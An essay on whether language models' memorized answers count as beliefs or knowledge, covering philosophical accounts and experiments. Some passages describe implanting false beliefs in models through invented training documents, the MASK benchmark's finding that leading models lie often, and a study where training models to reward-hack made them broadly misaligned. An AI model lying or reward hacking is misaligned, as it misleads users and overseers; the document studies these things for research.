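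A simple program that picked each word based on the previous 999 would mostly copy passages from its data, and Lederman and Mahowald think its output would be meaningful in the same way. A memorized sentence about mercury fits this description well, because people wrote it and the model can reproduce it without believing it.

Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can also explain new sentences, though these are harder. They imagine a program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and produces "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has written this sentence before, but it is meaningful (though false) because its words and structure come from human writing. They suggest that language models similarly produce intelligible text because their training text was intelligible.

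Newly invented names are a more serious problem. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, in which case it can't have inherited this reference.

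They consider whether the name's reference could come from the people who gave feedback during training, built the model, wrote the prompt or read the output, but doubt each suggestion. It is simpler to suppose that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. If interpretivism is correct, such cases are evidence that models have beliefs and intentions.

A memorized answer is not evidence that a model believes it, because copying explains the answer completely. But it is not evidence against belief either. A librarian who hands a reader a photocopied page may know a great deal about the subject or nothing, and the reader can't tell which from the page. A model could therefore have beliefs in general but express none when it repeats a stored answer.

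### Exam answers as displays

Even a person's exam answer may not be an assertion. Williams and Bayne, citing William Alston, note that answering a question may not be a paradigm case of assertion, and exam answers are further from the paradigm than answers to ordinary questions. The candidate's task is to produce what the examiner will mark as correct. Candidates who know that the answer key has a mistake therefore have a reason to give the key's wrong answer, whereas someone advising a friend about a broken thermometer has good reason to give the right one.

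A puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942 helps to distinguish displaying an answer from asserting it. It is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both parts could be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief. But an exam candidate could sensibly write "The answer you want is B, but I don't believe it." If B says that mercury is liquid, the candidate has displayed the accepted answer without asserting that mercury is liquid.

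*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve language models recognize this kind of difference. In one test, a pupil called Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The models accepted this more often when Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding the second half as a comment. The increase averaged 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary, coherent sentence, the increases were only 6 and 15 points.

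The models did not seem to reach these judgements by working out what a speaker in Robin's position would say. When Zheng and colleagues described a Robin who disbelieved something despite good evidence for it, and asked what she could assert, the models chose only the statement that matched her belief. But when they asked who might say the paradoxical sentence, the models included her. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not a requirement on speakers. The models' judgements about Robin are therefore weak evidence that they treat their own answers as assertions.

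Benchmark answers are at least as close to displays as exam answers are. When testers only compare the probabilities of the four answer letters, the model doesn't output anything that could be an assertion. When it does output a letter, its training may have rewarded it for matching answer keys, and then it is unclear whether the answer's function is to describe metals or to match the key. Both functions lead to the same output unless the key is wrong.

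An answer can express a belief without being an assertion. A chemist who takes an exam only for the marks may write "B" because she believes that mercury is liquid at room temperature and sees mercury listed under B. Her answer meets all three conditions, whether or not she is telling the examiner anything. A model's benchmark answer could also meet them if its belief about mercury led it to the letter.

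## Experiments that tell a repeated string from a belief

It is hard to find out what produced a model's answer about mercury, because its training data contained so much other text about the metal. Researchers have more control if they teach a model something false. For example, bakers usually bake cakes at 350°F (177°C), so a model is unlikely to have learned 450°F (232°C) from ordinary text. If researchers teach it that bakers use 450°F and it starts to treat that temperature as normal, they can test how far the change extends beyond the words they taught.

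In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in models and measured belief depth, which is how much an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. Belief depth has three parts: generality (whether the model uses the claim in related tasks), robustness (whether it keeps to the claim under scrutiny and challenge) and internal representation (whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements).

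### Three ways to implant a claim

The researchers implanted the claims one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta. For each claim they wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it was true, including supporting evidence and consequences. They then tried three methods:

- Prompting: Another model, Claude, wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one.
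- Direct editing: A program changed some of the model's weights so that a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking is" led to "450°F".
- Document training: The model trained on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Direct editing is the most like storing a memorized answer, since it ties one piece of text to another.

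To test generality, the researchers set tasks that did not ask about the claim. For the claim about cakes, these included writing code for a smart oven, making a web page with a recipe, answering questions about temperature safety in commercial bakeries, and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot their ovens run. Claude judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth better, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

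Prompted and document-trained models usually used the implanted claims in such tasks, though less reliably when the claims were blatantly false. Directly edited models mostly did not, and often picked up one consequence of a claim without the rest. Although the training documents were all in English, the document-trained models gave answers that fitted the claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, which a stored English sentence could not explain by itself.

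The prompted models did much worse on robustness. The researchers told models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find errors in texts that supported the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while document-trained models usually kept to it. One claim was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when 59% had rejected it. When asked to find the error in a text with the false result, the prompted model corrected the result. The document-trained model disputed a detail of the resulting abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

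Plausibility made a large difference to document training:

| Kind of claim | Example | Result of document training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days | The model used and defended the claim |
| Earlier event | Kansas voters approved the amendment | The model used and defended the claim |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | The model mostly used and defended the claim |
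| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | The model used the claim less reliably and often gave it up under scrutiny |

The results for the most recent events are less impressive than they look, because the real events were surprising and many of the false versions were already more plausible to the original model than what happened.

### Repetition, variety and pretence

The researchers also varied how many different instructions they used to generate the 40,000 documents. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Using more instructions made little difference to the models' answers to direct questions but greatly improved their performance on the related tasks. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar with biographies. A tester who asks only direct questions could therefore mistake a heavily repeated text for a well-integrated belief.

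For blatant falsehoods, repeating the training documents affected even the direct answers. One such claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment and that most code reviewers obey it. The share of the model's answers that fitted this claim was 80% when it trained once on 40,000 documents, but 50% when it trained repeatedly on 2,000 documents for the same total amount of training.

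A model might also use a claim it doesn't believe because it is playing along. To check this, the researchers told the original model to pretend that the claims were true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. In another test, where a wrong answer would have caused real harm, the pretending model kept to the false claim much less often than the document-trained model did for earlier events and subtle falsehoods. Pretence therefore does not seem to explain most of document training's success.

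However, robustness is not always a sign of belief. A bare stored "B" is very robust in one sense, since no argument about metals will change it. A believer should change its mind when it has good reason to. Slocum and colleagues found that models often gave up an implanted claim when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But search results supporting the false claims also swayed the original model, so this may reflect a general tendency to trust search results.

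Attributing the training documents to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made little difference to whether the models accepted their claims. A notice saying that a document was false reduced acceptance only of blatant falsehoods. The models could recognize the notice when asked about it, but apparently did not otherwise use it as a reason to distrust the documents. This counts against the idea that they accepted the claims because they trusted a source, as Sperber's traveller trusts the railway employee.

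Other experiments suggest that training on documents can have shallower effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training on these documents changed the sentiment of models' answers to directly related questions, but not the models' behaviour in other tasks. The choice of subjects may partly explain the difference, since few tasks require a view of the gig economy in the way that an oven program needs a temperature.

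In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably. But when later training taught them to do it, they still became broadly misaligned, as if they still associated it with bad behaviour. Telling models during that later training that reward hacking was acceptable prevented the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training adds new associations more reliably than it replaces existing ones.

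### A model with two laws of gravity

One of Slocum and colleagues' models gave conflicting evidence about what it believed. The researchers trained it on documents to implant a false law, that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. Under this law, doubling the distance would leave an eighth of the force instead of a quarter. After training, the model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false.

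The model could apply the formula to new problems, so it was not just repeating a string. A tester who had set only physics problems would reasonably have concluded that it believed the law, but one who had asked only for criticism would have concluded that it did not.

The wording of the request may explain part of the difference. Asking for errors implies that there are some, which may lead a model to draw on the large amount of correct physics in its original training. But the wording cannot explain all of the difference, because models given the same request usually missed the error when the implanted claim was plausible. It would help to know how often the gravity model also "corrected" a text that stated Newton's law.

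On a dispositional account, this looks like one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases, since the model has some dispositions of someone who believes the inverse-cube law and some of someone who rejects it. An interpretivist can predict the model's behaviour better by considering the kind of task than by attributing either belief to it across all tasks. A representationalist would ask whether the state that supplies the formula is also available when the model judges whether the formula is true, and it seems not to be. The fairest description is that the model relied on the false law for calculation without fully believing it. Saying that it secretly knew the truth would leave out how it solved the problems.

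### Predicting a model's answers from one degree of belief

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models treated a claim as true or false, but beliefs are often uncertain. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number, a degree of belief, could account for a model's answers to many questions about the same case. They used 500 cases from each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

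Each case came with 16 prompts. Three were questions about how likely something was, to be answered with a number, a range or a verbal scale. The other 13 were about decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Some were bets. A bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise is worth accepting when the probability of disease is above 1/3. Other prompts gave that threshold directly, or described missing a case as twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. These three kinds of decision prompt should all lead to the same decision.

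Let z be the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease, between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision, the researchers assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

where α and β are fixed for each prompt and β is positive. A higher degree of belief must therefore make "yes" more likely. After estimating these numbers from one set of cases, they took new cases, inferred z from the three probability judgments and predicted the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse.

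They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases with different responses that the predictions ranked correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. Capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Weaker models also often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision, a difference that largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

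These were uncertain judgments about individual cases, and the models reasoned before answering. In a further test with two models, about half of the variation in repeated probability estimates for the same case depended on the reasoning the model wrote before giving its estimate, so that reasoning partly determined the degree of belief. These results don't show that a memorized "B" expresses a belief, since a model can have coherent views about kidney disease and still recite an answer about mercury.

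The design could be adapted to memorized items, though. Researchers would need many multiple-choice questions, including some that the model finds difficult. If it were almost certain about all of them, there would be little variation to predict. They could train the model on copies of half the questions paired with a randomly chosen letter, and then infer z, its degree of belief that this letter marks the correct option, from bets and reworded questions. For the original wording, they would add a term to the formula:

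log-odds of outputting the letter = α + β × log-odds of z + γm,

where m is 1 if the model trained on that question with that letter and 0 if not. If γ is close to zero, the stored pairing adds nothing to what the belief already predicts. Suppose instead that α = 0, β = 1 and γ = 4, and that the other answers suggest a degree of belief of 0.2. The formula predicts the letter 20% of the time without the training and 93% of the time with it. Most of the model's tendency to output the letter would then come from the stored pairing.

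### The consistency check in MASK

The MASK benchmark uses a simpler check of whether a model gives the same answer to a neutral question three times and answers any indirect questions consistently with it. If the answers conflict, or the model does not seem to know, Ren and colleagues record that it has no belief and do not count its later statement as a lie. Larger models passed this check more often.

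The check works well against guessing but is much weaker against memorized answers. A model that picked one of four answers at random would give the same answer all three times in only 1 of 16 cases, while a model that outputs a stored "7" with a probability of 0.98 each time would do so in 94% of cases. For propositions about numbers, there are no indirect questions that might expose the problem. A language model wrote the benchmark's neutral questions, which is a safeguard because their wording may not match any text the tested model has stored.

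Two other figures support the benchmark but don't settle this question. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and the final results matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. This mainly shows that the automatic judge classifies answers much as people do. The researchers also asked GPT-4o in a follow-up whether its statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest, but they could have come from the same stored text as the original neutral answers. The ten leading models in early 2025 lied in 26.6% to 63.0% of the examples, though recited neutral answers could have inflated these figures.

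### A test battery for "7"

Qwen2.5-7B completed, from its opening words, a problem that asks for how many integers n greater than 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. If a model correctly answers "7", a tester might wonder whether it believes that exactly seven such integers exist.

The tester could use the following items, asking for immediate answers without written working:

| Item | A model that believes there are exactly seven | A model with only a stored "7" |
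|---|---|---|
| "16,777,216 is a whole number raised to the power n. How many values above 1 can n have?" | It answers 7 | It has no stored answer for this wording |
| "Are there more than five?" and "Are there more than nine?", with the question reworded | It answers yes, then no | It guesses, or gives the same answer to both |
| A bet that gains 1 point if there are exactly seven and loses 4 otherwise, and the same bet on eight | It accepts the first if it is confident enough and declines the second | It has no reason to treat the two bets differently |
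| A story in which Amira writes each possible n on its own card and shares all the cards equally between two friends | It notices that seven cards cannot be shared equally | It has no reason to object |

The yes-or-no questions come in a pair because a model might tend to answer yes. They also need new wording, or the model could recall "7" from the original text and compare it with five without connecting it to powers. The bets need a larger loss relative to the gain than Smolin and Wilder's, which are worth accepting at a probability of 1/3 or less. A bet that gains 1 point or loses 4 is worth accepting only above 4/5, so it also tests how confident the model is. The story is the hardest item because it never mentions the number seven.

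Another common test is to change the numbers, for example by replacing 24 with 36. The correct answer is then 8, because n can be 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 or 36. This tests whether the model can solve problems of this kind, but not whether it believes the original proposition. A pupil who learned from a teacher that there are seven integers for 2²⁴ may firmly believe it without knowing how to work out the answer for 2³⁶. Someone who knows the method can answer the new question without ever having thought about 2²⁴. The test can still help show where an answer comes from, since a model that outputs "7" again is probably reacting to the familiar wording.

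The battery is also harder to interpret when the model is skilled. A capable model may count the divisors of 24 without writing anything down and pass every item. It would then have good grounds for believing the proposition when it answers, but the tester could not infer that the model believed it beforehand, or that its original "7" came from a belief. This problem is smaller for facts that nobody can calculate, such as which metal is liquid at room temperature.

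### What a pass or a failure proves

Suppose a believer would pass each of five items with probability 0.9 and a non-believer with probability 0.5. If the items are independent, a believer is (0.9 / 0.5)⁵ ≈ 19 times as likely as a non-believer to pass all five. But the items are rarely independent. If the model answers all five by the same quick calculation, passing all five gives little more evidence of belief than passing one.

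A model could also have memorized the battery, especially if it is on the web. The tester can reduce this risk by writing new items after the model's training ends. Combining 20 wordings, 10 settings and 5 kinds of task gives 1,000 possible items. To pass purely by look-up, a model would need a separate entry for each one, which is unlikely for anything but Block's machine.

It is harder to rule out that a model is reciting stored material in new settings. One claim in Slocum and colleagues' experiments was that traders unconsciously prefer prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to estimate the tuition income of certain finance courses, the document-trained model mentioned the supposed effect, an invented brain-scanning study and a hedge fund's 23% improvement in prediction. All of these details came from the description its training documents were based on. The model cited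 them as reasons for the courses' growth, which is a relevant use of the claim. But a model that inserted the same passage whenever finance came up might also have satisfied the judge.

The researchers found that basic document training made models bring up the implanted subjects too often. Mixing in web pages and putting a special tag at the start of each document reduced this. Models mentioned the subjects at similar rates when asked what false information they had recently learned and when asked what true information they had learned, so a mention showed that a subject was prominent, not that the model believed the claim. A good item should therefore have an answer that changes if the proposition is false, as the story about the cards does.

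A failed item may show only that the model could not retrieve the information in that form. A model that believes mercury is liquid might fail a question about thermometers because it does not connect the two. To check for this, the tester could use the same format for facts the model clearly has, and give a hint that does not reveal the answer. If the hint restores correct answers across the battery, the model had the information but could not easily retrieve it. Whether it believed the proposition before the hint depends on how accessible information must be to count as a belief. MASK's label "no belief" is therefore too strong for some inconsistent answers.

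### What probes track

Probes, which look inside a model, have similar problems. Herrmann and Levinstein found that adding the word "not" to simple statements could make truth probes fail. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about how to classify things such as airlines and plants, then applied it to the implanted claims. For most claims, the probe classified the false version as true and the original fact as false. It did so for both document-trained and prompted models, even though the prompted models often gave up the same claims when challenged.

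The probe may therefore detect what a model is treating as true in the current conversation, which may differ from what it believes more generally. Consistent with this explanation, the probe's readings changed more for prompted claims than for document-trained ones when the researchers instructed the models to scrutinize their beliefs.

They also built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained the probe to separate true statements from false ones on all but one topic, then tested it on the topic left out, repeating this for each topic. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. After document training, however, it missed all the events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five earlier events. Apparently, the model's activity for these claims was too close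 to its activity for true statements for such a probe to tell them apart.

The probe may have detected the style of the invented documents, so the claims it did identify were not necessarily ones the model disbelieved. It relied partly on internal features associated with what is normal or unsurprising, and the documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. The researchers had included implanted true claims to reduce this risk.

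*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers need the same methods to check whether an implanted belief has taken hold as they do for any other belief. They know which documents the model trained on, but they cannot test a probe by simply assuming that the model believes those documents. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear-cut beliefs that are easy to check. If so, a probe may match some of these tendencies and not others.

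Memorized letters need a control because Slocum and colleagues often applied their probe at the answer letter. A high reading at "B" could mean that the model represents the claim about mercury as true, or only that it expects "B" after that question. Researchers could separate these two explanations by training a model on copies of the question with a wrong letter, while checking that it still treats mercury as liquid elsewhere. If the probe then gave a high reading at the wrong letter, it would be tracking the stored answer instead of the belief about mercury.

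## Whether a memorized answer can be knowledge without being believed

People often say that someone knows an answer when they mean only that the person can give it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), the philosopher John Hawthorne points out that if someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the right reply may just be the number who answer "Vienna". Testers who use benchmark scores to measure what a model knows count the same way. The model might then seem to know a memorized "B" even if it does not believe it.

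### Why knowledge is supposed to require belief

On the traditional analysis, a person knows a proposition p if and only if p is true, the person believes p, and the person is justified in believing it. Nearly all epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) now think that these conditions are not enough, but most still regard each of them as necessary. They call the claim that knowing p entails believing p the entailment thesis. If it is true, it settles the matter for the letter model, the imaginary model that has stored only "B" with the text of the question about metals:

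1. Whoever knows p believes p.
2. The letter model does not believe that mercury is liquid at room temperature.
3. So the letter model does not know that mercury is liquid at room temperature.

The three main accounts of belief all support premise 2, so a defender of the letter model has to reject premise 1. Hawthorne's example of the students doesn't give them a reason to, because the weak sense of "know" that some philosophers find in such examples still requires a true belief. It drops only the requirement of justification.

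Some apparent counterexamples to premise 1 are easy to answer. Walter comes home, sees that his house has burned down and says "I don't believe it". The usual reply is that Walter does believe it, since he then phones his insurance company, and that his words only convey how hard it is to accept.

Maria Antognazza rejects the thesis that knowledge requires belief for a different reason. On her view, knowing something means directly apprehending it, and people can believe only what they do not directly apprehend, so no one can both know and believe the same thing. Her view does not support saying that the letter model has knowledge either, because copying a letter from an answer key does not amount to directly apprehending mercury.

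### Radford's examinee

Ambardekar's *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief* describes a more serious counterexample, which Colin Radford presented in 1966. Jean, a French Canadian, sincerely says he knows no English history. Tom quizzes him anyway. Jean hesitates, needs prompting and is fairly certain his answers are wrong, but he gets five out of ten right, including 1603 as the year of Queen Elizabeth's death. When Tom tells him so, Jean says he might have "picked that up on a Shakespeare course or somewhere". Radford held that Jean knew Elizabeth died in 1603, because he remembered it, but did not believe it.

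Jean's score makes it very unlikely that he was only guessing. If all ten questions had asked for a year, and he had picked each at random from the right century, his chance of getting at least five right would have been about 1 in 40 million. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, someone who guesses gets at least five out of ten right about 8% of the time. A few correct multiple-choice answers are therefore much weaker evidence of memory than a few correct dates.

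Some philosophers, including Keith Lehrer, replied that Jean did not know the date because he did not believe it. David Armstrong thought the case was too unclear to test a theory. Radford suggested that philosophers disagreed with him because they had learned the traditional analysis from too narrow a range of examples.

### What people say about Kate

If Radford was right about that, people without philosophical training should find knowledge without belief less strange. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested this with passers-by on a university campus. In their version of the story, Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Queen Elizabeth's death to a friend a few hours earlier. When she reaches the question about it, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, cannot recall anything, decides she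 has to guess and writes "1603".

Each participant read one story and answered one question about it, with 30 people per question. When asked whether Kate knew that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, 87% said yes, while 37% of those asked whether she believed it said yes. The study also used four other stories, including one about a professor who has good evidence that athletes are as able as other students but treats them as less intelligent. Across all five stories, 77% of those asked about knowledge attributed it to the character, and 41% of those asked about belief did.

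One explanation is that people avoid saying "she believes it" when they could say "she knows it", because "believes" can suggest that she doesn't know. To check this, the researchers tested another version in which Kate wrote "1613", a false date. Nobody can know a false date, so participants no longer had this reason to avoid "believes", but only 27% said that she believed it. The difference between 27% and 37% was not statistically significant, though groups of 30 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. The control also suggests that participants judged Kate's belief mainly by how she felt, since she feels the same in both versions but has a memory of only the correct date.

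Other results were less clear. When asked whether Kate "thought" the queen died in 1603, 77% said yes, perhaps because some people took "thought" to mean "guessed". 21 of 40 people said yes when asked in general terms whether someone can know something without believing it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel conclude only that the thesis that knowledge entails belief is not obvious and that its defenders need to argue for it.

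They also suggest why someone could know something without believing it. Following Gilbert Ryle, they treat knowledge as a capacity to get something right and belief as a tendency. A juggler may be able to keep six balls in the air but drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Kate has the capacity to produce the right date, at least if "1603" came from her earlier studying, but in her panic she lacks the tendency to rely on it.

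### A belief hidden by panic

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, agree that Kate knows the date but argue that she also believes it. She does not consciously endorse it, but people rarely consciously endorse what they know. A sleeping adult, for example, still knows that 7 + 5 = 12. On their view, knowledge requires dispositional belief, which they describe as information available to the mind for endorsement. Kate's panic hides this disposition without removing it, just as careful packaging stops a glass from breaking when someone hits it without making the glass less fragile. Kate will probably recall the date once she calms down.

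They first asked the same people both questions about Kate, since asking separate groups cannot show whether any one person would attribute knowledge and deny belief. Of 35 participants, 18 did both, which strengthened the case against the entailment thesis. They then asked a new group whether Kate still believed the date in the sense that she held the information in her mind, even if she couldn't access it. Of these 46 people, 28 attributed both knowledge and belief, and only 9 attributed knowledge alone.

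The new wording gives people a definition of belief that Kate obviously meets, so their agreement may show little about what "belief" ordinarily means. Another version avoids this problem by adding Dave, who studied with Kate but has slept through the exam. It asks whether Dave believes the date before asking the original question about Kate. Of 53 people, 25 attributed both knowledge and belief to Kate, and 10 attributed knowledge alone. Thinking about a sleeping believer apparently made many people more willing to say that Kate believes the date.

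### Thin and thick belief

Panic cannot explain every case. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, report four studies and argue that belief requires mental assent while knowledge does not. In one of their stories, Karen's parents taught her at home that the earth is at the centre of the universe. She still accepts this at university, but she answers "true" to a statement on her physics exam that the earth revolves around the sun. Forty-six percent of participants said that Karen knows that the earth revolves around the sun but does not believe it.

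In another story, a border collie named Cassie barks four times when someone asks "What is 2 + 2?" Of the participants, 28% said that Cassie knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but does not believe it. This case is closer to a memorized answer than Kate's or Karen's, because nothing in the story indicates whether Cassie understands addition. People attributed knowledge to Cassie much less often than to Kate. The published percentages imply that only about half of the participants said Cassie knew the sum, roughly the same share as for Karen.

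The stories included a cash register, which Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2013), in *Belief through thick and thin*, left out of their own experiments because it raises deep questions about what has a mind and how people apply mental words to machines. People who say that a cash register knows what a customer owes, for example, might mean only that it displays the right amount. A survey about a language model would raise the same questions.

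Buckwalter and colleagues explain the other results by distinguishing two kinds of belief. A thin belief requires only that someone represent a proposition as true and store it as information. A thick belief also requires more, such as emotional endorsement, open agreement or acting on the proposition. Their example is Stewart, a physics student who can explain perfectly how the earth moves around the sun and the evidence for it, but who has always accepted his parents' teaching that everything revolves around the earth. Stewart has the thin belief that the earth revolves around the sun, but seems to lack the thick one. They argue that knowledge requires only thin belief, because knowing something is already a way of taking it to be true.

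They tested the distinction using the story of Karen, which inspired the example of Stewart, with 329 participants in three groups. In one group, 11% said that Karen believes the earth revolves around the sun. In another, where the story added that Karen later told friends she could not deny the evidence, 61% said so. The third group read the original story but was asked whether, at least on some level, Karen thinks that the earth revolves around the sun, and 66% said yes. The share who attributed knowledge without belief fell from 37% with the original question to 12% with the "at least on some level" question. In a follow-up, the researchers added that phrase to the question about knowledge too, and the share was 8%.

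To check whether people would say that almost anyone "thinks" almost anything "on some level", the researchers invented Sloan, a student who has done no work for an astronomy course and picks option B at random on a question about the gravitational constant. B is correct, but only 28% said that Sloan thinks so on some level, and 17% that he knows it on some level, so people evidently required more than a correct answer.

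These studies are good evidence that "believe" has more than one ordinary use, but the entailment thesis still has a problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the belief in the traditional analysis is outright belief, which is close to being sure or having settled the question. Kate is not sure of the date, so if the thesis is about outright belief, its defenders have to deny that she knows it. If the thesis is about thin belief, she can know the date, but the thesis then implies much less about confidence than it seemed to.

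### What Kate has and a stored letter lacks

Someone might argue that a memorized letter is like the date Kate gives, because both are correct, both come from earlier exposure to the answer, and neither comes with conviction. If Kate can know without believing, perhaps the letter model can too.

But the cases differ in what they lack:

| Case | Where the answer comes from | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
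| Kate writes "1603" | Her memory of studying the date | Confidence |
| Karen answers "true" | Her physics course | Acceptance of what the course taught |
| Cassie barks four times | Apparently training | Perhaps any grasp of the numbers |
| Sloan picks "B" | Chance | Any stored information about the constant |
| The letter model outputs "B" | A stored link between a text and a letter | Any grasp of what "B" says about mercury |

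Kate understands the question. She has an idea of what a queen is and what it is to die in a certain year, and once she calms down she can use the date to work out whether Elizabeth was alive in 1610. Karen also understands the theory she rejects. Their cases may show that someone can know a proposition without being confident of it or accepting it, but they do not show that someone can know it without understanding it.

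Comparing Kate with the packaged glass leads to the same conclusion. When her panic passes, she can again recall information about the queen. A change of format can also keep a model from giving a stored answer, as the standard chat format did with many of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics answers. But if the letter model's answer reappeared after such a change, the model would still be giving only a letter.

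The capacity account does not require belief, but the letter model does not have knowledge on that account either. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that knowledge requires having information stored and available to guide action. Kate's capacity concerns the date itself, so she could also use the date to choose between two options or to correct a friend. The letter model can only output one letter after one text, and it loses even that ability if a tester rewords the question.

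Ambardekar offers another possible case of knowledge without belief, which involves more understanding than Kate's. Saraswati's textbooks do not give the year of Queen Elizabeth's death. One says that she died in the year the "Father of New France" sailed to Canada, and another says that Samuel de Champlain sailed there a year before the 1604 Treaty of London. Saraswati remembers the French word "Père" on a statue of Champlain and realizes that he may be the "Father of New France", in which case the year would be 1603. She is cautious, so she suspends judgment, but she writes "1603" because she has to write something. Ambardekar argues that her evidence is just sufficient for knowledge, though she does not fully believe the answer.

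Saraswati probably doesn't know the date before she checks it, since her evidence doesn't rule out that someone else was the Father of New France. But even if Ambardekar is right that she does, Saraswati reaches the date by reasoning about what the sentences say, which the letter model can't do.

A survey could test whether people's judgments depend on this difference. Suppose the question about Queen Elizabeth has four options, with 1603 under B. In two stories, Kate has learned the date. In two others, she has learned only "Question 40: B" from a leaked answer key and marks the letter without reading the question. She is calm in one story of each pair and panics in the other. If each story were given to one group of 30 people asked about knowledge and another 30 asked about belief, the survey would need 240 participants. If most people denied that a calm Kate with the leaked letter knew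 when Elizabeth died, that would suggest they can overlook a lack of confidence but not a lack of comprehension.

### What the stored information is about

The letter model may still seem to have a thin belief. Thin belief requires only stored information, without conviction or endorsement, and the model has stored a correct answer. Buckwalter and colleagues accept that it may sound odd to say that a computer storing the information that p "believes" p, but they find it much less odd to say that the computer thinks that p on some level.

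The computer in their example, however, has stored the information that p, which requires more than storing something from which somebody could learn p. Suppose the letter came from a key that is right for 97% of questions. A person who has the option list and learns that the model stored "B" can raise their confidence that mercury is the answer from 25% to 97%. But they could learn just as much from the printed key, which has no beliefs, thin or thick. The information about mercury becomes available only when someone combines the letter with the list, and the letter model has no stored list.

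The letter the model stored depends on what the answer key said. If the key had said "C" by mistake, the model would have stored "C", even though mercury was still liquid and still listed under B. So at most, the model has stored the information that "B" comes next. Even if that counted as a thin belief, or as knowledge, it would be about the text rather than the metal.

A stored sentence is a less obvious case, since "Mercury is liquid at room temperature" does encode p. But a thin belief also requires the model to represent p as true, and the model may have memorized the opposite sentence just as firmly. To represent p as true, it would have to treat the two sentences differently, such as by relying on only one of them when answering other questions.

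The idea of thin belief does make a difference for a model that has stored the fact itself and can use it. Such a model could have a thin belief about mercury even if it expressed little confidence, or if its training had led it to deny having any beliefs, because thin belief doesn't require endorsing or avowing anything.

### Whether a believed answer is knowledge

Suppose a model does come to believe that mercury is liquid at room temperature, but only because an answer key says "B" and option B is mercury. It may still not know this, because a belief can be true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* cites Bertrand Russell, Keith Lehrer and Marshall Swain as proponents of the widespread view that a lucky true belief is not knowledge. For example, if William believes for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he did not know that it would.

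A correct answer is not lucky just because it was learned second-hand. Kate knows the date of Queen Elizabeth's death only because other people recorded it and passed it on, and most people who know that mercury is liquid at room temperature have never handled any. Philosophers call this knowledge by testimony. If an answer key can be testimony the way a textbook is, a model could in principle gain knowledge from it.

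Whether the model's belief in a memorized answer is justified depends partly on what justification is. Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Taking answers from a key that is right 97% of the time is such a process. Internalists hold that justification depends only on the believer's internal states, such as its evidence. They need not require that the model can defend its belief, since most people could not defend their belief that five plus five is ten. But if the model has kept no trace of the key and has no other information about mercury, it is hard to say what its evidence would be.

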